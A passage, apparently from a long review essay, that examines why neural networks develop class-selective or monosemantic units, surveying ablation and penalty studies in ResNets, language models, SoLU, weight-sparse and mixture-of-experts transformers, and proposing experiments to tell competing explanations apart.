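If networks don't need so much class selectivity, it is unclear why they learn it. Ranadive, Thakurdesai and colleagues (2023) studied the start of training to find out, in *On the special role of class-selective neurons in early training*. They trained ResNet-50 networks, which have four main blocks of layers, on ImageNet for 90 epochs, or passes through the training images. Class selectivity rose sharply in every block during the first epoch. Over the next few epochs, it fell in the first three blocks but stayed high in the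 last.

In the first three blocks, class selectivity fell while the networks were still getting better at the task, so whatever favours class selectivity early in training does not keep increasing it in those blocks.

The researchers then penalised selectivity in those three blocks with α = −20. When the penalty began at epoch 5, the network did almost as well as an ordinary one. When it began at the start of training, training and validation accuracy were both clearly worse, and the network had not caught up after 60 epochs. Delaying the penalty by one epoch avoided most of the harm. A weak penalty of α = −1 made little difference whenever it began.

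They also rewarded selectivity, for either the first four epochs or just the first, and this lowered accuracy too. They conclude that networks learn roughly the right amount of selectivity by themselves.

An experiment by Ranadive and colleagues suggests that early selectivity is less critical to successful training than they claim. When they applied a penalty on selectivity for only the first four epochs, the network recovered by epoch 20. The harm lasted only when the penalty started early and continued. Early selectivity may therefore help a network reach a solution that later works without it, but the network can catch up once the penalty is removed.

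A strong penalty might delay learning even if selective units had no special role. With α = −20, a mean index of 0.3 adds 6 to the loss, while guessing at random among 1,000 classes gives a cross-entropy of 6.9. An untrained network could therefore lower its loss substantially by making its units respond equally to all classes, without learning to classify anything. This objection is weaker at α = −5, where early suppression still did more harm than late suppression.

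The researchers suspect that selective units provide a crude shortcut early in training. The network behaves almost linearly at that stage, and class information from early layers could pass almost directly to the output through skip connections, which carry activations past some layers. In support of this, they found that early and late blocks had very similar representations during the first epochs, but not afterwards. Suppressing selectivity early in training also harmed the performance of smaller ResNets, although only their last two blocks showed the initial rise in selectivity.

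Ablation gives only partial support. In the first and third blocks, removing selective units did more damage early in training than later. But in the first three blocks, removing units in random order did more damage at every epoch than removing the most selective units first. Selective units were more important only in the last block. These tests removed many units at a time, so redundancy between a few units probably doesn't explain the results. The selectivity index may be partly responsible, because it can give high scores to nearly silent units, whose removal would change little.

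### Selective units in language models

Recent experiments on transformers have mostly removed units from trained models. *Polysemanticity or Polysemy?* (2026) examined units that distinguish between the meanings of a word such as "match" or "light". In models with up to 345 million parameters, removing about 50 of these units changed the predictions three to five times as much as removing the same number of other units. In models with 12 to 13 billion parameters, the ratio was only 1.2 to 2.1. The changes were tiny in absolute terms at every model size.

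The effects were specific to a word's meaning, though. In tests of 53 words in GPT-2, removing the units for one meaning raised perplexity by 0.55 on sentences that used the word in that sense and lowered it by 0.10 on sentences that used the other. Perplexity measures how poorly a model predicts text, so lower is better. The selective units carried information about particular meanings, but the models depended on them only slightly.

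Other results are similarly modest. In *A Study of Crosslinguistic Influence in Language Models* (2026), removing units associated with syntax lowered accuracy on a grammar test by about 3 per cent. *Emergent Semantic Role Understanding in Language Models* (2026) describes removing units selective for roles such as "agent" (the one who performs an action) from models of four sizes before fine-tuning them. Removing the agent units lowered the overall score by 1.0, 1.2 and 0.2 points in three of the models and raised it by 5.8 in the fourth. These results are weak evidence, because each figure comes from a single run and none of the models scored above 8 per cent before the units were removed.

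A few units can be critical to a network even when most are not. *The Achilles' Heel of LLMs* (2025) reports that masking just three units in Qwen2.5-72B, a model with 72 billion parameters, raised its perplexity from 5.5 to over 51,000. Such a large increase suggests that these units matter for almost all text, unlike grandmother cells. It also shows that an average over units could miss the ones that matter most.

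*Emergent Specialization* (2025) found a less extreme version of this pattern in language models such as the Pythia family. Removing most units barely affected the loss, but a small group that emerged during training had a large effect on the prediction of rare tokens (words or parts of words). These units raise or lower the probability of rare tokens as a group, so they are specialised but not dedicated to single words.

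*Learning Towards Emergence* (2025) provides the closest equivalent in a language model to the selectivity penalty, adding a loss term that suppresses the most monosemantic units. Previous work had inhibited no more than 100 units, too few to matter much in a large model. The method assumes that monosemantic units encourage rote memorisation. It also starts from models that have finished their main training, so it can't show whether they needed such units earlier. The ResNet-50 experiments suggest the timing could matter.

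### Being useful and being favoured by training

Training lowers the training loss, but most of these studies measured accuracy on new data. A network with only 500 images per class can lower its training loss by memorising some of them, so a penalty that hinders memorisation may improve test accuracy while raising the training loss. ResNet18's two-point gain in test accuracy is therefore compatible with selective solutions having a lower training loss.

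Training accuracy is closer to the quantity of interest, but finding that it falls whether selectivity is raised or lowered still does little to explain why networks are selective. Adding a term to the loss does not make any new weights available to the network. If ordinary training already finds the lowest cross-entropy, pushing selectivity up or down can only raise the cross-entropy or leave it unchanged. The same would be true of many other properties, such as the average size of the weights, whether or not they were useful in themselves.

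Measured selectivity also depends on the choice of classes. A unit that responds only to beds is highly selective for a feature, but it may have a modest class selectivity index because beds appear in several kinds of room. Morcos and colleagues acknowledge that they did not measure selectivity for features. Leavitt and Morcos cite a 2018 study by Jumpei Ukita in which removing units selective for edge orientation did more damage than removing less selective ones. A network could therefore depend on units narrowly tuned to features but depend little on units tuned to its output classes.

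Units can also be selective without being necessary. ResNet20 did equally well with less than half its usual class selectivity, but ordinary training did not produce that solution. One reason may be that some class selectivity is hard to avoid. A unit that responds to blue will probably respond more strongly to ships and aeroplanes than to the other classes in CIFAR-10, even if the network does not need a ship detector. A class selectivity index of zero would require the unit to have the same average activation for all ten classes.

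The ResNet20 result therefore suggests that selective solutions are not much better, though they could still be easier to reach. Jermyn and colleagues found the same distinction in their small networks, where the learning rate determined how monosemantic the units were even when the loss was the same.

Ranadive and colleagues describe a follow-up study in which Leavitt and Morcos found that increasing class selectivity made networks more robust to adversarial attacks, which are small changes to an image designed to fool the network. Reducing selectivity made them more robust to more natural distortions. Standard training does not reward either kind of robustness, so these benefits cannot explain why networks become selective.

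## What happens when sparsity is built into large networks

Building sparsity into a network adds a pressure that ordinary training lacks. Researchers have done this to language models in three ways, mostly hoping to make single units easier to understand.

Sparse activations limit how many units are active for each input, so units respond to fewer inputs on average. The inputs that activate a given unit are not necessarily related to one another.

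Sparse weights limit how many connections a unit has. If ten later units need a feature, reading it from one unit takes ten weights and reading it from four units takes 40, so a tight limit favours keeping the feature in one unit. The limit does less to prevent unrelated features from sharing a unit. Two features that each have one incoming and one outgoing connection need four weights in total whether or not they share a unit, much as sharing did not increase the L1 penalty on activity.

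Sparse routing divides a layer into many smaller networks, called experts, and sends each token to only a few of them. Each expert's units are therefore inactive for most tokens and may have fewer features to represent.

Sparse autoencoders, by contrast, leave the finished model unchanged. They find directions, which typically combine a very large number of units, as Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda note in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*. A clean sparse-autoencoder feature is therefore no evidence that the model has a selective unit. It can also be weak evidence about the model's features, since Shi and colleagues cite a 2026 study in which autoencoders whose directions had barely moved from their random starting values scored close to fully trained ones on several common tests.

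### Softmax linear units

Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Softmax Linear Units*, changed the activation function of the hidden units in transformers. Their function, SoLU, makes the units in a layer compete:

SoLU(x) = x × softmax(x).

Softmax turns the inputs to a layer's units into positive shares that add up to 1, with much larger shares for larger inputs. Suppose a feature activates one unit out of four, giving the inputs (4, 0, 0, 0). SoLU turns these into about (3.8, 0, 0, 0). If the network spreads the same feature evenly over all four units, the inputs are (2, 2, 2, 2), a vector of the same length, and SoLU turns them into (0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5). The feature keeps about 95 per cent of its strength when it activates one unit, but 25 per cent when it is spread over four.

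On its own, SoLU seemed to make units much more interpretable, but each model performed only as well as an ordinary one 30 to 50 per cent smaller. Adding LayerNorm, which rescales a layer's activations to a standard size, fixed this. With LayerNorm, all the models, from one layer to 64 layers and about 50 billion parameters, performed like ordinary models within 5 per cent of their size. The main comparison is therefore between models of nearly equal size and loss.

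Evaluators, including some of the researchers, spent one or two minutes on each of 660 units without knowing which model it came from. They read about 20 passages that strongly activated the unit and called it interpretable if one rule explained at least 80 per cent of the strongest activations. In models with up to 40 layers, SoLU raised the share of interpretable units from about 35 to 60 per cent. In the 64-layer model, the share rose only from 33 to 42 per cent. With 60 units tested from each version, that is a difference of about five units, which could easily be due to chance.

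A 16-layer model with the extra LayerNorm but without SoLU scored about halfway between the other two versions, so competition between units may not explain the whole gain.

LayerNorm may also have undone some of SoLU's effect. When a feature spread across units is the only one active, SoLU shrinks the whole pattern and LayerNorm enlarges it again. To check this, one researcher sorted about a thousand examples of activity, before and after LayerNorm, from a unit that responded to "left" and "right". After LayerNorm, the unit's weak activations were much more likely to be unrelated to those words. This was an informal, unblinded check of one unit, but it fits the team's suspicion that features important to the loss were still represented in small activations, which would be missed by looking only at the units' strongest responses.

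Elhage and colleagues regard the recovery in performance as circumstantial evidence for superposition, since the models improved once they could again spread features over many units. The evidence is weak, because LayerNorm could also have helped by correcting the scale of the activations, which is why they originally added it.

A unit could be labelled "interpretable" even if it responded to more than one thing. One that responded to any phrase about music would have qualified, and the evaluators did not look at weak activations. The butterfly unit in AlexNet would have passed a similar test. The researchers later wrote that they had become more pessimistic about the measure, because a unit can respond to one thing when strongly active and to many others when weakly active. They thought this was a particular risk with designs that encourage strong activations to be monosemantic, as SoLU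 does.

Some of the units they describe were nonetheless narrow. Three units each seemed to respond to the word "die" in only one language (German, Dutch or Afrikaans). In several cases, a unit in a small model seemed to split into narrower ones in a larger model. For example, a unit for hexadecimal text gave way to units for particular hexadecimal characters. The capacity view would predict this, but the researchers noticed these examples while exploring and did not count such cases systematically.

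### Transformers with very few connections

In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI trained small transformers in which as few as one weight in 1,000 was nonzero. After every training step, they set all but the largest weights in each matrix to zero, gradually reducing the number they kept over the first half of training. They also made the activations mildly sparse, allowing only about a quarter at each point to be nonzero.

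Weight sparsity can create a privileged basis where a network would otherwise lack one. Transformer layers pass information to one another through a list of numbers called the residual stream. In an ordinary transformer, this stream can be rotated almost freely if the weights are adjusted to compensate, but in a weight-sparse one, that adjustment would turn most of the zero weights into nonzero ones and exceed the limit on nonzero weights. Single positions in the stream, called channels, can therefore become meaningful, as units can.

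The researchers trained the models on Python code and wrote 20 simple tasks, such as deciding whether to close a string with a single or a double quotation mark. For each task, they searched for the smallest circuit that could still do it when they froze the rest of the model at its average activation. The circuits in sparse models had about a sixteenth as many connections as those in dense models, which have no limit on nonzero weights. The researchers did not measure how selective the units were.

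That comparison matches the models for loss but not for size or computation. Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as dense models of similar ability, and at a fixed size, making a model's weights sparser worsens its loss. Some of the sixteenfold difference follows directly from the design, because a circuit with a given number of units has fewer connections when most of the weights are zero.

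The circuits contained simple units, but few of those described resemble grandmother cells. In the circuit for quotation marks, one unit was active for both kinds of opening mark. Another was positive for a double mark and negative for a single one, so it distinguished the two. In a circuit for closing nested lists, the strength of one channel's activity represented the current list's nesting depth. These units are closer to the single-factor units in the theory of activity costs than to units dedicated to one item.

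Gao and colleagues also checked whether each part of the quotation-mark circuit responded to exactly one thing throughout the training data. Only some did. In more complex tasks, concepts were often still spread over several units that also had other functions. They suggest that a little sharing of units between concepts may be useful to a network, or that their models, with widths in the thousands, were still too narrow.

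They also tested whether units could work as simple switches by replacing each activation in a circuit with one of two values. The circuits could often still do their tasks. The results were noisy, but the replacement generally worked better in models with more nonzero weights, even though models with fewer had smaller circuits. Weight sparsity may therefore simplify a network's connections without making its units more like all-or-nothing detectors.

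*Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) reports that a substantial share of the nonzero weights in weight-sparse transformers can be explained individually, which is not true of dense models. This is further evidence that the connections in sparse models are simple, but a weight can have a clear function even if the units it connects respond to several things.

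### Units that see only some of the text

In a mixture-of-experts model, a small network called a router scores the experts in a layer for each token and selects the few with the highest scores. The layer's output is

y = Σᵢ gᵢEᵢ(x),

where Eᵢ(x) is the output of expert i and gᵢ is the weight that the router gives it, which is zero for experts it does not select. The layer is equivalent to one very wide layer in which most units are switched off for any given token.

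Routing therefore makes units more selective in the sense that they are active for fewer tokens. If a model uses 6 per cent of its experts for each token, and the experts are the same size, the average unit can be active for at most 6 per cent of tokens, even if every unit responds to every token its expert receives. It is harder to tell whether units also become more selective among the tokens they receive.

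In *Sparsity and Superposition in Mixture of Experts*, Chaudhari, Nuer and Thorstenson (2025) added experts to the small autoencoder from *Toy Models of Superposition*. They compared a dense network that had 20 hidden dimensions for 100 features with networks that split the same 20 dimensions among 4, 10 or 20 experts. The dense network had the most features per dimension, and this number fell as experts were added. Features could overlap and interfere only with others in the same expert.

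Although the networks in these comparisons had the same total size, the dense network had a consistently lower reconstruction loss, by about 0.03 to 0.08. The gap narrowed as the researchers added experts. Sharing dimensions helped the dense network, and dividing them among a few experts removed some of that benefit.

The fall in features per dimension may also be smaller than it appears. The measure takes a sum over experts, weighted by pₑ, and divides it by k, the number of experts active at once. The paper describes pₑ both as the probability that the router uses an expert and as the expert's average gating weight. Dividing by k gives a true average if pₑ is a probability, but makes the result k times too small if pₑ is an average gating weight. In the second case, the measure would exaggerate the fall, because k increased from 1 to 5 as the number of experts increased from 4 to 20.

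When Chaudhari and colleagues call a network "more monosemantic", they mean that its features overlap less, not that each feature lines up with a single unit. The hidden layers are linear, so the features in an expert with several dimensions can still be spread across its units. Only the network with 20 one-dimensional experts rules this out, because each of its experts has a single hidden unit.

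In *The Expert Strikes Back*, Herbst, Wermter and Lee (2026) examined the units of 12 large language models using 58 concepts, including parts of speech and features of computer code. For each concept, they picked the k units whose average activation differed most between tokens with and without the concept, then trained a simple classifier on only those units. If the classifier does well with k = 1, a single unit carries enough information to identify the concept.

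Each classifier received an F1 score, which combines precision and recall and has a maximum of 1. Classifiers using a single unit often scored nearly 1 in mixture-of-experts models but did much worse in dense models. The advantage was greatest for models that used the smallest share of their experts. Mixtral-8x7B, which uses a quarter of its experts for each token, scored lower than Qwen3-30B-A3B, which uses about 6 per cent.

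Most of the comparisons were between models with similar numbers of active parameters, meaning those used for each token. In one comparison, OLMoE-1B-7B did better than the dense OLMo-7B, which has about the same total size but seven times as many active parameters, so total size alone does not explain the difference. The models were not matched for loss.

Their method may make the experts' units look more selective than they are, because it tests an expert only on the tokens that the router sends to it. The researchers began with equal numbers of tokens with and without the concept, but routing can upset that balance. If a share q of the tokens that reach an expert have the concept, a classifier that always answers "yes" has an F1 of

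2q / (1 + q).

This is 0.67 when q is 0.5 but 0.95 when q is 0.9. Unless the researchers rebalanced the classes after routing, an expert that received mostly LaTeX could give a nearly perfect score for LaTeX without any selective unit. They also searched every expert in every layer for the best classifier, so models with more experts had more chances of a high score. Both effects would tend to grow as routing becomes sparser, so they could explain part of the trend. Herbst and colleagues acknowledge that the router has already filtered the tokens, and they did this deliberately to study what happens within each expert.

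The test also doesn't show that a unit responds to nothing else. A unit that responds to both nouns and closing brackets could identify nouns almost perfectly if the test contained few closing brackets. In *Explaining the Roles of Experts in Mixture-of-Experts LLMs for Personalization* (2026), the same kind of classifier again did better on mixture-of-experts models than on dense ones with similar numbers of active parameters, and the gap remained wide when the classifier used only one unit. This extends the result to concepts related to personalisation, but doesn't show that units respond only to those concepts.

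### Training for and against monosemantic units

Yang, Venhoff and colleagues (2025), in *Mixture of Experts Made Intrinsically Interpretable*, designed a model called MoE-X to have more monosemantic units. They first trained ordinary transformers on records of chess games, because the state of the board provides known properties to look for. For each property, they found the hidden unit that identified it best, then averaged these units' F1 scores over all properties.

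Wider hidden layers scored higher. A model with 16 times as many hidden units as inputs to the layer averaged 0.53, compared with 0.45 for a sparse autoencoder trained on a model a quarter as wide, with a similar total number of parameters. Making activations sparser usually helped too, although the sparsest models were not always the best. An L1 penalty was hard to tune and ineffective at reducing the number of active units.

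These comparisons between widths do not hold model size fixed, and a wider layer has more units from which to pick the best. An average of 0.53 is also far below what a set of grandmother cells would score. If a unit's precision and recall were both 0.53, nearly half of the positions that activated it would lack the property, and it would miss nearly half of the positions that had it.

MoE-X combines both findings by using ReLU units in its experts and sending each token to the experts likely to have the fewest active units. Yang and colleagues report that it performed about as well as dense models on chess and language, with more interpretable units. MoE-X also changes the width and the routing, so this result does not show that making units monosemantic leaves performance unharmed. The additional units could have made up for any loss from using units more selectively.

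*Learning Towards Emergence* adds a loss term that suppresses the most monosemantic units, which it treats as an obstacle to better performance. MoE-X instead encourages such units to make the model easier to understand. Both approaches could be right, since a unit can be easy to interpret and still be a poor use of a network's capacity. Neither project compares a model that encourages monosemantic units with an otherwise identical one that suppresses them.

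Using SoLU without LayerNorm, making weights sparse and dividing a toy network among a few experts all reduced performance, which suggests that building in sparsity often does so. These results fit the capacity view, but they are not conclusive, because each restriction also makes training harder or removes other useful solutions. For example, many units in the weight-sparse models stopped responding altogether, which Gao and colleagues attribute to their training method.

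### What appears without added pressure

About a third of the units in the SoLU experiment's ordinary models were judged interpretable, although those models were not designed to produce such units. In the earlier survey of GPT-2, GPT-4's explanations captured more than half of the variation in activity for only 1.7 per cent of units. The models differ, but much of the gap probably comes from the tests. GPT-4's explanations had to predict all of a unit's activity, whereas the SoLU evaluators judged only the strongest responses.

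Knauer and Rodner (2026), in *In Search of Grandmother Cells*, looked for highly selective units in TabPFN, a model pretrained to make predictions from tables of data. They gave it records of patients arriving at an emergency department and had it predict four outcomes, such as hospital admission. They then tested whether any of its units corresponded to a single diagnostic code.

Their measures start from mutual information, which is how much a unit's activation reduces uncertainty about whether a patient has a given code. Saliency depends on how the unit ranks against all the others:

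surprisal = −log(share of units with at least as much information about the code).

A unit's selectivity for a code is its surprisal for that code divided by its total surprisal for all codes. A selectivity of 1 would require the unit to carry less information about every other code than any other unit does.

TabPFN has 12 layers with 192 units each, so the highest possible surprisal is log(2,304), or 7.74. Most units were neither salient nor selective for any code. The table shows the unit with the best combination of the two measures for each outcome.

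| Outcome to predict | Code matched by the unit | Surprisal | Selectivity | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transfer to intensive care within 12 hours | Congenital abnormalities | 6.13 | 0.73 | 0.000002 |
| Admission to hospital | Transport accidents | 5.80 | 0.62 | 0.006 |
| Death in hospital | Transport accidents | 5.80 | 0.53 | 0.89 |
| Critical outcome | Transport accidents | 7.74 | 0.30 | 1.00 |

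The most selective unit ranked fifth of 2,304 in how informative it was about its own code, with a surprisal of 6.13. It was highly selective largely because it ranked so low for the other codes. Its p-value implies that there were about 20 codes in total, and its average surprisal for the others was about 0.12, compared with the 1 expected by chance.

The low p-value is valid only if a unit's ranks for different codes are independent, which is unlikely because many diagnoses occur together. A unit that carries little information about patients in general could rank low for many codes, which would make its selectivity look more surprising than it is. Ranks also don't show how much information a unit carries. If no unit carries much information about a rare code, even the top-ranked unit may barely respond to it.

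These units were also coordinates of TabPFN's layer outputs, not hidden units inside the layers. In transformers, the space of layer outputs usually has no strongly privileged basis, so there is less reason to expect features to line up with individual coordinates. A search of the hidden units might have found more selective ones. Knauer and Rodner conclude that some units are moderately selective for single codes, but that none they examined was a grandmother cell.

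## Experiments that would tell the explanations apart

Finding more selective units in one network than in another rarely shows what produced them. The 2014 networks that recalled lists had to keep more words apart than those that recalled single words, but their task was also harder. An experiment can separate the four views only if they predict different results and researchers decide in advance which result would count against which view.

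*Towards falsifiable interpretability research*, a 2020 position paper by Leavitt and Morcos, illustrates this with four versions of one claim. The weakest, that feature-selective units are the "foundation" of a network's function, can't be tested because it is unclear what would contradict it. The next predicts that researchers will find such units, but finding them means little without knowing how many would occur by chance. A better version predicts that removing them will lower test accuracy. The strongest predicts that removing a unit selective for curves will lower accuracy on images of round objects, in proportion to the unit's selectivity. If the network relies more on directions across many units, removing those directions should lower accuracy more than removing single units.

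Even the strongest version is flawed, because it concerns whether selective units are necessary, and removing units from a trained network can't show that. The comparison also favours distributed codes. Each unit's axis is one of many possible directions, so the best direction for a feature is always at least as selective as the best unit on the data used to choose them. A fairer test would choose both on one set of images, measure the damage from removing each on another set, and include random directions that carry the same amount of activity.

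Martin tested a related prediction for classes in a small network trained on CIFAR-10. A unit's selectivity for a class was only weakly related to how much removing the unit reduced performance on that class, and removing a unit rarely had the largest effect on the class it was most selective for.

*Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (2026) finds that newer causal methods come closer to Leavitt and Morcos's standard but don't meet it. It calls for a stable causal unit, predictable effects of interventions and clear criteria for success or failure. Testing claims about training pressures also requires experiments that change the training.

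### Five tests and their predictions

Researchers could repeat the 2014 list experiment with different layer widths and starting weights, or compare the axes of single units with random directions. They could also start training from a selective solution and from an equally accurate distributed one. Other experiments could vary penalties and noise one at a time, or penalise selectivity for features and measure the effect on training loss.

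Researchers have already compared unit axes with random directions and varied some of the penalties. The other three designs are new proposals, as are the controls and numerical criteria below. The predictions in the table are inferred from the four views, and supporters of those views might not accept all of them.

| Test | Interference between items | Activity costs | Shortage of units | Chance and starting weights |
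|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recall lists, varying layer width | Longer lists add selective units; single words add none at any width | List length has no effect unless training penalises activity | Wider layers add selective units, even for single words | Training adds none at any length or width |
| Compare unit axes with random directions | Unit axes stand out more after training on lists | Unit axes stand out if activity is costly and cannot be negative | Unit axes stand out more in wider layers | Unit axes stand out no more than before training |
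| Start from selective and distributed solutions | Distributed solutions become selective, but only with lists | Distributed solutions become selective, but only with an activity cost | Selective solutions become mixed if units are scarce | Both largely keep their original selectivity |
| Vary penalties and noise | Little effect at a fixed list length | An activity cost adds selective units; weight decay alone does not | Width matters more than any penalty | An L1 penalty concentrates each feature on the unit where it started strongest |
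| Penalise selectivity for features | Training loss rises for lists but not for single items | Activity rises, but training loss need not | Training loss rises most for common, important features | Training loss rises no more than when random directions are penalised |

More than one explanation can be right. For example, if longer lists and wider layers each increased the number of selective units, interference and a shortage of units would both matter.

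### Repeating the list experiment

The first step is to rerun the 2014 experiment in its original software. Martin describes those networks as having starting weights between −1 and 1, a learning rate of 0.01 and an update after every list. Their optimiser also limited the size of each step before adding momentum. If the selective units reappear, researchers can switch the settings one at a time to those in Martin's replication until the units disappear. If they don't reappear, the interference view loses its main evidence.

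The count should include only the units that training adds. Martin's figures allow a rough version of this for the vocabulary of 30 words. Averaged over list positions, his trained networks with smaller starting weights had about one more word unit than untrained ones when they learned single words, and about eight more when they learned lists of seven. With larger starting weights, the excess was about five in both cases. The rise from one to eight hints at the list-length effect that Martin's own tests did not detect, but it could be chance, because each condition had only five trained and three untrained networks. Errors can't explain the rise, because the trained networks recalled all their lists perfectly, so Martin scored every word in them, as he did in the untrained ones.

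The following design, which is a proposal, would give a clearer answer.

| Part of the design | Choice |
|---|---|
| Task | Recall lists of 1, 3 or 7 words, in any order, from a vocabulary of 30 |
| Hidden layer | 20, 200 or 800 units |
| Starting weights | The original range, or a quarter of it |
| Networks | 20 random seeds in each of 18 conditions, 360 networks in all |
| Measure | Number of units with a B-sel above 0.1 for a word, averaged over list positions |
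| Baseline | The same count in the same network before training |
| Effect of list length | An excess at least 8 units larger for lists of seven than for single words, in layers of 200 units |

The narrowest layer has fewer units than there are words, and the other two have more. If a shortage of units prevents selectivity, units should be more selective in a layer of 200 than in a layer of 20, even in networks that learn single words. A pilot would have to show that networks with 20 units can recall lists of seven words. If they can't, that condition should use shorter lists.

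Changing the width also changes how the network starts. The original networks began each list as if every hidden unit had an activation of 0.5. With 200 units and weights spread evenly between −1 and 1, the total that a unit receives from the others before the first word has a standard deviation of

√(200 × 0.5² × 1/3) ≈ 4.1.

The nine active input units for a word add a total with a standard deviation of only 1.7. With 800 units in the widest layer, the total from the recurrent weights would have a standard deviation of 8.2, which would make many more sigmoid units start close to fully on or fully off. Halving the range of the recurrent weights in that layer keeps the standard deviation at 4.1. The narrowest layer needs a range about three times as large as the original.

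Twenty seeds should be enough to detect a difference of eight units. In Martin's untrained networks with the original weight range, about 39 of 200 units passed the 0.1 cut-off. If units pass independently, that count has a standard deviation of about 5.6. The difference between a network's counts before and after training then has a standard deviation of at most about 7.9, unless training makes the counts more variable. With 20 networks per condition, the standard error of the difference between two list lengths is

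7.9 × √(2/20) ≈ 2.5 units.

A true difference of eight units would therefore give a 95 per cent confidence interval above zero about nine times in ten. If the true difference were zero, the whole interval would fall below eight about as often, so the experiment could count against the interference view rather than merely fail to support it. The researchers should also report the count at the original cut-off of 0.5. In the 2014 networks with this vocabulary and overlapping letters, an average of 21 words had their own unit at that cut-off after training on lists of seven, while networks trained on single words typically had less than one such unit. A few networks would be enough to detect a difference that large.

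If longer lists add selective units only with the original weight range, list training probably makes selective solutions easier to reach from those starting points. If the effect appears with both ranges, selective solutions are more likely to have a lower loss, although only a direct comparison of losses would show this.

Martin describes a 2019 study in which Lakretz and colleagues found units in an LSTM language model that tracked whether a subject was singular or plural. Removing these units harmed the model's choice of verb when another noun came between the subject and the verb, but not when the two were close together. This fits the interference view, but testing it properly would require a second model trained on text without such long-range dependencies.

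### Comparing unit axes with random directions

If single units are special, their axes should match something outside the network better than random directions do. De Varda, D'Elia and colleagues (2026) tested this in 12 language models in *Partially canonical axes in large language model representations*. They took a target, such as a unit in another model, and used one set of sentences to find the unit in the model being tested that correlated best with it. They then measured the correlation on other sentences, and repeated this after rotating the tested model's activations.

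In comparisons of the small model Pythia-160M with other models, the average correlation between best-matching units fell from 0.27 to 0.25 after a random rotation. The drop was small but occurred for every pair of models. Squaring the correlations suggests that a unit's best match explained about 7 per cent of its variation before rotation and 6 per cent afterwards. The drop was about the same size for two copies of Pythia-160M trained from different seeds.

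Recordings from the language regions of people reading the same sentences also matched the models' own axes better than randomly rotated ones. Random rotation lowered the average correlation from 0.065 to 0.054 in one experiment and from 0.071 to 0.052 in a second. de Varda and colleagues found the same pattern for grammatical features and for ratings of word meaning. But the best rotation they could find matched the targets considerably better than the models' own axes, so they describe the axes as "partially canonical". They also report that Khosla and colleagues found privileged axes in networks for vision and hearing, and in the corresponding brain areas.

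None of this shows that the units are narrowly tuned. Two models could each have a unit whose activation increases with sentence length, and those units would match well even though they respond to nearly everything. A test of selectivity should therefore compare the units' selectivity scores with those of an equal number of random directions in the same layer. The class selectivity index is unsuitable because activations along random directions can be negative. Maximum informedness works for any direction, and so does B-sel if each direction's activations are first rescaled to run from 0 to 1.

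Researchers should also give the units equal variance before rotating them. Suppose one unit in a layer of 100 has 100 times the variance of each of the others. After a random rotation, that unit accounts for about half the variance along a typical axis. The rotated axes then resemble one another and match most targets poorly, even if nothing else about the original axes is special.

Brown, Vyas and Bansal (2023), in *On Privileged and Convergent Bases in Neural Network Representations*, tested whether a network can adapt to different axes. They took an image network with 92 per cent accuracy on CIFAR-10, rotated a layer's activations just before the nonlinearity, froze that layer and retrained the later ones. Accuracy fell significantly, and rotating several layers in turn lowered it about as much as leaving those layers untrained. The network's accuracy therefore depended on its axes, but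 the experiment doesn't show that its units were selective.

But networks trained from different seeds did not end up with the same axes. Brown and colleagues paired units across two networks to get the closest possible match. Except at the narrowest width, two trained networks matched less well than two untrained ones. Later layers matched much better when one network used frozen copies of the other's first two blocks. Chance in the early layers therefore strongly influences which axes a network uses, even if the network depends on those axes once it has learned them.

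These findings don't contradict those of de Varda and colleagues, because one study compared trained networks with untrained ones and the other compared units with rotated directions. A test of training pressures needs both baselines, because ReLU switches off each unit separately, so the units of an untrained layer can already differ from random directions. The effect of training is the advantage of unit axes over random directions after training, minus the same advantage before training.

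### Removing the preferred axes

Elhage and colleagues describe a privileged basis as an incentive for features to align with units. Changing the activation function can show how strong that incentive is. *The Spotlight Resonance Method* (2025) introduced activation functions with different preferred directions and found that activations clustered only around the new directions. This is good evidence that the activation function helps determine which axes activations cluster around, but they can cluster around an axis that isn't selective for one class or item.

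*Contravariance Theory* (2026), which compares artificial networks with brains, argues instead that privileged axes emerge from the task's constraints. Both explanations could be right, since the task may determine which features a network needs while the activation function determines where they are easiest to represent.

A further proposal is to use an activation function with no preferred axes at all. It would multiply the whole list of inputs to a layer, h, by a number that depends only on its length:

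f(h) = g(|h|)h.

If an activation function f only rescales the hidden vector h by an amount that depends on its length, then f(Rh) = Rf(h) for any rotation R, because rotating h doesn't change its length. The next layer can then undo the rotation exactly. If selectivity depends on the activation function, networks that use f should be no more selective along unit axes than along random directions, though they might still have directions dedicated to single items.

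Other parts of training can bring preferred axes back. De Varda and colleagues note that the Adam optimiser, which sets a separate step size for every weight, may encourage features to align with units. Dropout, L1 penalties and normalisation of individual units also treat unit axes differently from other directions. The control networks would therefore need plain gradient descent, starting weights drawn from a normal distribution, and no dropout, L1 penalties or unit normalisation. Researchers could then add these and Adam one at a time to see which bring selective units back.

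The comparison of axes also needs a separate measure of how crowded the layer is. Shi and colleagues use the number of features per dimension that a given type of decoder can recover. If units become more selective while this number stays the same, the features have probably only moved closer to the unit axes. If the number falls, less crowding could explain the increased selectivity.

### Starting from both kinds of solution

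Another experiment would start training from a selective solution and from a distributed one with the same loss. If selective solutions are better, the distributed network should become more selective. If the starting weights determine the outcome, each network should stay roughly as it began.

The two-factor example from the theory of activity costs provides a small test. Two factors vary independently and evenly between −1 and 1, and two ReLU units have to represent both exactly. The selective solution gives each factor its own unit. Rotating it by an angle θ, and increasing the biases so that neither unit goes below zero, gives a distributed solution with no reconstruction error. Their total mean squared activation is

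8/3 + 2|sin 2θ|.

The activity cost is 2.67 for the selective solution, 4.40 at 30 degrees and 4.67 at 45 degrees. With an activity cost and a fixed read-out norm, the network that starts at 30 degrees should return to the selective solution. Starting at exactly 45 degrees would be a mistake, because the cost peaks there, so its slope is zero and the network might not move even though a solution with a lower cost exists. Without an activity cost, neither network has any error to correct, and the researchers would have to add a little noise to the targets to see whether the networks drift.

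For larger tasks, researchers could create the two starting points by training one network with a reward for selectivity and another with a penalty on it. Once both networks reached the same task loss, they would remove the reward and penalty and continue training. In the list task, the interference view predicts that the unselective network will become selective if it keeps recalling lists, but not if it learns only single words.

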